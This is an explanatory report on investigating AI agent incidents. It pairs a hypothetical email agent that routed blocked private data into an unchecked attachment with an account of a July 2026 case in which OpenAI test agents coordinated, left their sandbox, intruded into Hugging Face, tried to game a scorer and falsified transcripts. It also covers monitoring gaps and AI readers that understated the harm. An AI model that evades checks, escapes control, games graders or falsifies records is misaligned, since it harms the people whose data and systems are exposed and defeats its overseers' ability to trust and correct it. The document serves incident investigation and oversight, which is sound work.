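None of this would help much with the courier's email, because even a perfect result would show only that the email agent wrote all of it, which nobody disputes. The text does not record the block, the check's failure to examine attachments, or what the operator saw. Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery cannot repair an altered record or check whether anyone broke a rule, and they do not offer it as a substitute for logging.

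### Classes of cause and the evidence for each

The timeline shows what the agent did at 10:02:47 but not why. To generate explanations, Ezell and colleagues adapt methods used to analyze accidents in aviation and other industries. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sort the causes into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | A possible cause in the email case |
|---|---|---|
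| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | The policy check reads only the text |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent worked with | The database tool returns whole records, or the courier's email contained a hidden instruction |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, to understand, to decide well or to carry out an action | The agent took the rule on private data to cover only the text |

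Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two classes, so investigators who stop at "the agent misunderstood" have not found anything the company can repair. "Cognitive error" describes a flaw in observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume agents think as people do. The classes overlap, and the researchers advise putting a factor in whichever class best points to a repair.

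The classes describe what went wrong with the agent and aren't meant for the person who approves its work. But the four kinds of cognitive error come from research on people, so an investigator can also apply them to the operator. P-12 missed the customer record because of the window.

Ezell and colleagues try out the framework on EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Microsoft has since fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They can tell from public information that the software failed to filter the email and that Copilot had access to an inbox where an attacker could place text. They cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate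 prompts, the model's reasoning trace and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

Their list of what developers and deployers should record is based on problems like this one. It separates what belongs in every incident report from more sensitive material, which developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request.

| Kind of information | In every incident report | Kept for investigators |
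|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts relevant to the incident | Full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Change logs, training methods and test results, plus secure access to the model for reconstruction |
| Tools | Name, version, instructions and what each tool lets the agent do | What the agent attempted, the errors, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

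The request for a tool's state is easy to overlook. If the agent changed the customer's address during the run, a copy of the database from the next day would not show what the agent had originally read. The list includes the results the software returned to users, but a deployer has to add the approval screen and the time the operator spent on it.

An explanation is useful if it predicts something that other explanations do not, and the investigator should start with the predictions that are easiest to check. If a hidden instruction made the agent attach the record, the instruction will be in the stored copy of the courier's email. If the agent routinely attaches customer records, attached records will also appear in runs that had no block.

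Suppose the log for 2 March, the day before the email, shows the customer record attached in 9 of 60 runs with a block (15%) and 4 of 1,940 runs without one (0.2%). This suggests that the block contributed to the attachments. But runs that trigger a block also involve more private data, which may itself make an attachment more likely. To separate the two effects, the investigator has to change the block and keep everything else the same.

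### Replaying the run

Rerunning the courier's request once would show little about the original incident. The model may respond differently to the same input, and the tracking service may now report the order as delivered. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on comparing a rerun with the original, and notes that stored text alone cannot restore them.

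*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a procedure in which software repeats every recorded action in a copy of the environment and confirms that each response matches the original exactly. The software then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue. For comparison, it does the same with the original action left in place, so that any side effect of the restoration appears in both sets of runs. The method assumes an environment that always gives the same response to the same action. For the email agent, the investigator would have to supply the stored replies from the database and the tracking service.

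*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) says investigators must measure how closely a replay matches the original run. Comparing two sets of replays from the same restored copy gives a valid result for that copy, but only a check against the original run can show whether the result applies to the incident. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats deciding which reconstructed runs are good enough to analyse as a separate problem.

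In the email case, the investigator restores the run to the moment after the block, with outgoing mail disconnected, and varies only the notice the agent receives. The figures are invented.

| Notice to the agent | Runs | Runs in which it attached the customer record |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded notice: "no date of birth or payment data to outsiders" | 100 | 38 |
| A neutral request to rewrite the draft | 100 | 6 |

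A single replay with the recorded notice would probably have shown no attachment, and the company might have dismissed the incident as impossible to reproduce. Rarer behaviour takes more replays to detect. If the agent attached the record in 2% of replays, all ten replays in a set would fail to show it about 82% of the time.

The agent's rate of attaching the record was 32 percentage points higher with this notice than with the neutral one (95% interval about 21 to 43), so in the restored run this notice made the agent more likely to attach it. With the neutral notice, the agent attached the record in only 6 of 100 runs, so at most about 6 of the 38 attachments would have happened anyway. At least 32 of the 38, or 84%, depended on the notice, before allowing for sampling error. If the restoration is faithful, the investigator can therefore say that the block probably led to the attachment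 in the actual email, but not that it certainly did.

The company cannot tell from the rates whether the agent was evading the rule or had misread it. It could do a third set of runs with "this rule also covers attachments" added to the notice. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test on a model that appeared to resist an instruction. The resistance disappeared once researchers clarified which instruction took priority. If the email agent also stopped attaching the record, a misreading would be a good explanation, though an agent that had exploited the loophole might also stop once someone closed it. The company should rewrite the rule in either case. If the agent kept attaching the record despite the clearer notice, the company would have a much more serious problem.

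Investigators can vary other things in the same way. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, keeps all the earlier steps identical, and attributes any change in the agent's behavior to that document. This attribution is valid only if the agent would have behaved the same way again with the document present. Most models vary between runs, so it is better to compare rates over many runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for single steps, by having the agent take a step again and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes, which is a reasonable start but an easier test than a real incident.

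Changing one factor at a time can mislead when causes combine. The disclosure by email needed three faults: the agent attached the file, the check ignored it, and the window did not display it. If removing any one of them would have prevented the disclosure, each looks like the whole cause when tested alone. For combined effects, *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, which average the difference each factor makes over every order in which the factors could be added. When all three faults are necessary, only the last one added makes a difference. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the effect. These shares divide the effect fairly, but they do not show who should have known better.

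It is also possible that neither change would have prevented the incident alone. If the operator would have clicked "approve" whatever the window displayed, repairing the window would have prevented nothing, and neither would a more careful operator with the old window. An investigator who tested only one change at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Ezell and colleagues describe a real case from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the problem.

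The investigator can test comparable colleagues, since P-12's decision on the morning of 3 March cannot be repeated. In a hypothetical test, 20 operators receive the email in the old window during ordinary work, and 20 others receive it in a window that displays the customer record. Eighteen operators in the first group approve it, compared with five in the second. If the window had no effect, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The result shows that the window changed the decision for most operators, and that most of P-12's colleagues would also have approved the email in the old window.

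### Assigning responsibility

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why the order of the investigation matters for the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

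One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, while the control room's design problems appeared at the end of one report. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

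Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. When the aircraft's angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct action. Elish notes that the autopilot's certification covered the software but not the handover to the pilots, so by the official standard only the pilots could have malfunctioned.

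Operators are not always blamed for accidents. When a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that early publicity makes unfair blame more likely. This is plausible, but a few chosen cases cannot show how often it happens, and she studies public perception, not legal liability. Her comparison of what the operators knew and what they had the authority to do is still a good basis for a finding.

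For the email, the investigator can ask the same things about everyone whose decisions shaped the run.

| Who | What they could know | What they could do | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator P-12 | Nothing about the customer record. The email said only "details attached", which fits the delivery form | Reject or edit the email | Not responsible for the disclosure |
| Manager P-07 | That nothing would check attachments | Delay the release, or have someone check the files by hand | Responsible for the unchecked file |
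| The team that built the window | That the working rules require operators to see every attachment | Display them all | Responsible for the hidden file |
| The model's provider | Possibly that the model moves blocked data into files | Warn deployers | Undecided until the provider shares its tests |

P-12 spent nine seconds on the email, not long enough to read all of it. The report should list this as a separate finding, because careful reading would not have revealed the file. The manager should find out whether nine seconds is normal and whether the workload allows more time.

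Now suppose that the window had displayed the customer record, open at the date of birth, and that P-12 had no queue, knew the rule and could reject the email freely, but approved it anyway. P-12 would then bear a substantial part of the responsibility. Calling this a system failure would be unfair to the customer and to colleagues who do the job properly, and would make the approval step pointless. P-12's fault would not remove P-07's responsibility for the unchecked files. Similarly, the NTSB criticised both the operator and Uber over the Tempe crash, although Elish quotes the police chief as saying early on that the company was probably not at fault.

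### Correcting the faults and checking the correction

The company should make the policy check examine attachments, make the window display them, and let the agent retrieve only the fields it needs. The first two changes are separate safeguards, so if one fails, the other may still stop the email.

To check the repairs, the investigator can replay the run from the block with the new versions. The investigator should also test the agent on obstacles it has not met before, such as a blocked attachment, and count private data that leaves in any form, including an image or a shared link. Even if 300 replays leak nothing, the true leak rate could still be up to about 1%, by the rule of three. The investigator should also send ordinary emails with legitimate attachments through the new check, since staff who face constant false alarms will soon ask for another waiver.

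The company also has to review the runs made before the pause. Version 3.1 of the check was live for nearly twelve days, which at 2,000 runs a day is about 24,000 runs. A program can search all their attachments for labelled private fields, and each match may mean another customer to inform. P-12 and anyone who heard early on that the operator was to blame should get the findings in writing.

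## What the records showed in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to explain what hundreds of agents had done over several days, and each company held only part of the evidence. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, and it intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment. Some agents found a way to exchange messages, left the environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

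No person approved these actions. OpenAI's staff relied on automated alerts and could stop a test once they knew something was wrong, so the oversight was closest to reviewing actions after they happened. The human-AI pair was the agents and the staff who ran and monitored the tests, and the published evidence covers the agents far better than the staff.

### Three accounts and the records behind them

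Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 27 July it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a forensic timeline from the victim's side. OpenAI's report, which draws on the company's internal systems, came out in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside view of how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

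| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records used | Its own logs, and agents' logs from an outside system they had passed through | Logs and files from its research systems, and runs from training and testing | A copy of the agents' message board, and transcripts of their actions and reasoning traces |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to late July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
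| Main counts | About 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters | 41 servers on which agents ran code; 198 of 898 test tasks that no model had solved | About 1,200 agents on the board, 700 of them in the attack; over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts |
| What it added | What the agents did inside Hugging Face | Whose agents they were, and what staff had seen earlier | How the agents worked together, and the reasons they gave |

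Hugging Face could see what happened on its servers but not how many agents were involved. Its timeline, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, describes "an autonomous AI agent" at work for roughly two and a half days. Wijk and colleagues, who could match messages to the agents that wrote them, counted about 700 participants. The agents shared credentials and tools, so their entries in Hugging Face's logs probably looked like the work of a single intruder. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that Hugging Face also could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI told the company on 20 July and announced it publicly the next day.

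The 700 agents that took part in the attack were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A company could truthfully report either share, and readers would draw very different conclusions about how readily these agents take part in an attack.

The accounts also disagree about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By then the agents already had a way to produce the passing answers, and many were confident that nobody could complete their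 task as intended. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

The second explanation is more convincing because, unlike the first, it accounts for why agents that already had the answers would look for them. The evidence for it comes partly from reasoning traces, which can leave out what influenced a model, but the messages between agents also support it. Hugging Face's logs could not have settled the question, since an agent would search the same private test data for either reason. The answer affects the repair, because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little about agents that are trying to deceive a scorer.

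Hugging Face's logs leave other questions about intent open. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recorded actions failed. It also quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agent had sent every destructive command to the cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. The agent may have been acting cautiously or testing which commands would work.

OpenAI also had the results of every earlier attempt at the test. In those results, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because they couldn't solve their tasks. Some of the 198 may still have been possible, although the test's developers estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of all the tasks were impossible.

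### What OpenAI's staff saw before 20 July

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face on 11 July. The entries below come from OpenAI's own report.

| Date | What people or monitoring software noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
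| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using a shared software server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Agent activity made the server unavailable, and responders found that somebody or something had gained an administrator's control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
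| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, recognised its own part and stopped the tests |

The alert of 27 June worked. Two weeks before the intrusion, the people it reached correctly identified both the test and the message board. The failure came when they then judged that the test could continue. A week later, when the server went down, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

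That gap probably shaped the repair. OpenAI treated the July outage as a break-in to a server and closed the routes the agents had used, but did not deal with the agents' tendency to look for one another and cooperate. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents set up a new board on the rebuilt server. As in the email case, people who did not know one part of what had happened repaired a real fault and left another in place.

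OpenAI says that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to those leaders. This could mean that nobody told them, or that somebody told them without explaining what it meant. The report also does not give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test run. To judge their decision, an auditor would need the text of the alert, the handover notes between shifts, and the rule on who could stop a test. Those records would serve the same purpose as the inward-facing camera in the Tempe crash. Without them, an auditor cannot tell whether the responders were careless or whether anyone with the same screen and instructions would have made the same choice.

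OpenAI discovered its own role in the intrusion almost by accident. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. This detail appears in a timeline that the developer Willison compiled from OpenAI's conference talk on the incident. The two companies had been in touch about the intrusion three days earlier, but neither could make the connection until they compared specific records.

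### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and its report sets out new rules for the people who receive alerts. If the safety, security and research teams receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default was apparently to let a test continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule reverses that default, which makes it the most useful of the changes to what people do.

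The company is also writing down which agent behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part and who may order a pause. These behaviours include unauthorised coordination between agents. It is building tools to shut down tests across the company and working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. Several of these measures were still plans when the report came out.

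Another change extends the automatic monitoring of reasoning traces, which had concentrated on internal coding work, to the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, though it may well be true. An earlier alert might not have changed anything, since the one on 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. The monitor also depends on readable traces, which newer models may not provide.

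Staged alerts would be a better test of the new arrangements. OpenAI could send its responders realistic but harmless cases, like the seeded drafts in the email example, and measure how often they pause the activity within the half hour. It would also have to count how often they stop harmless work.

### Deciding which records to trust

Agents had falsified some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so they had to establish how much of the remaining material they could rely on.

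Their best check compared two records that the agents' activity had produced separately, the board and the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although pieces were missing from most transcripts. A sample of 100 supports a claim of about this strength, because even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the activity could still have come from agents outside the collection.

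The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. The investigators worked out a way to estimate when each action happened and tested it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

The copy of the message board was harder to verify. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before they were copied. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to do this in the transcripts but no successes, and they saw little reason for agents to try harder. They consider significant changes unlikely but cannot rule them out, partly because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. If OpenAI had regularly sent a fingerprint of the board to an outside party, a comparison would have shown whether messages had been changed.

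All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They argue that if agents had carried out more ambitious falsifications, moderately serious cases should have turned up too. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the search would have found such cases. The search missed at least one falsification the investigators already knew about, so the 7% is a minimum. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning traces, even while discussing how to disguise their actions, so the traces deserve some weight here.

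OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts in which, they say, agents had altered outputs, and they suppose that a grader would have worked from similar transcripts. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means a different set of logs. Anyone relying on OpenAI's monitoring would need to know which logs its statement covers.

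### Reading the records with AI

Nobody could have read all this material. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading full time at 240 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish 1,300 of them.

Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often directed further agents. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. The investigators spot-checked what they could and admit that they had to defer substantially to the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

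The AI readers also understated how bad the agents' behaviour was. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, but it made the assessment worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, and a person had to notice the problem.

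GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice for this work, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it lied to them, though they found no instance of this. They expect that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but in the time they had, they could not have investigated on this scale without AI.

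Hugging Face had the same difficulty with far fewer records. It used an open-source model, GLM 5.2, in its investigation, and Fortune quotes the company's warning that AI agents greatly increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Two practices would make a model's reading of the records easier to trust. Investigators can include transcripts whose contents they already know, as Wijk and colleagues did by accident with the falsification that the search missed. They can also have a second model, from a different developer, read some of the records and then study the cases where the two models disagree.

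### The terms of the outside inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company had planned only the first, from 29 to 31 July, but invited them back twice in August when they pointed out gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not use these to work out what share of agents joined the attack, because the selection left out many that did not. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they attacked anyone. The investigators learned only then that a name they had taken for a phase of some project belonged to an agent, usually one of the main organisers.

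The scope is the most serious limitation. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. The late-May sighting falls outside that period, and although the alert of 27 June falls within it, none of the questions covered what staff did about it. The agreement also expressly excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The account of the missed signals therefore comes entirely from OpenAI, which missed them. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser to its lawyers.

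OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from reasoning traces, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

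To address the worry about redactions, the investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is a good practice for other auditors to copy, because it lets them warn readers about a cut even when they aren't allowed to describe what was cut. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

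METR's independence is less clear. It took no payment for the inquiry but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000, and its work depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluation reports disclose this much, and the disclosure helps readers weigh the findings about the agents. It also gives a reason not to treat one invited inquiry as a substitute for a regulator that can demand evidence.

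People with no access to OpenAI have since partly checked the three main accounts. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files recovered from two public repositories where agents had stored their work. The files cover less than nine of the operation's roughly 108 hours. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which eight researchers published on 25 September, also relies on public evidence. It reports many previously unknown behaviours, including that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face. The three main accounts were therefore incomplete even about events that had left public traces.

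METR had set out what it wants from such inquiries in a proposal dated 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Three of its questions did not make it into this one:

- whether the behaviour is part of a wider pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it.

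Each requires more than transcripts of the incident. The first requires records of other incidents, and the third requires training records, which OpenAI searched itself. The company found that agents had tried to probe systems outside their task increasingly often during one of the main model's training runs.

Answering the second question requires experiments on the model, like the replays in the email case. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. It told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. Cutting off access reduced the risk of another intrusion, but it also prevented anyone from testing the model to find out why the first one happened. A future agreement could let outside investigators run a secured copy without any network connection.
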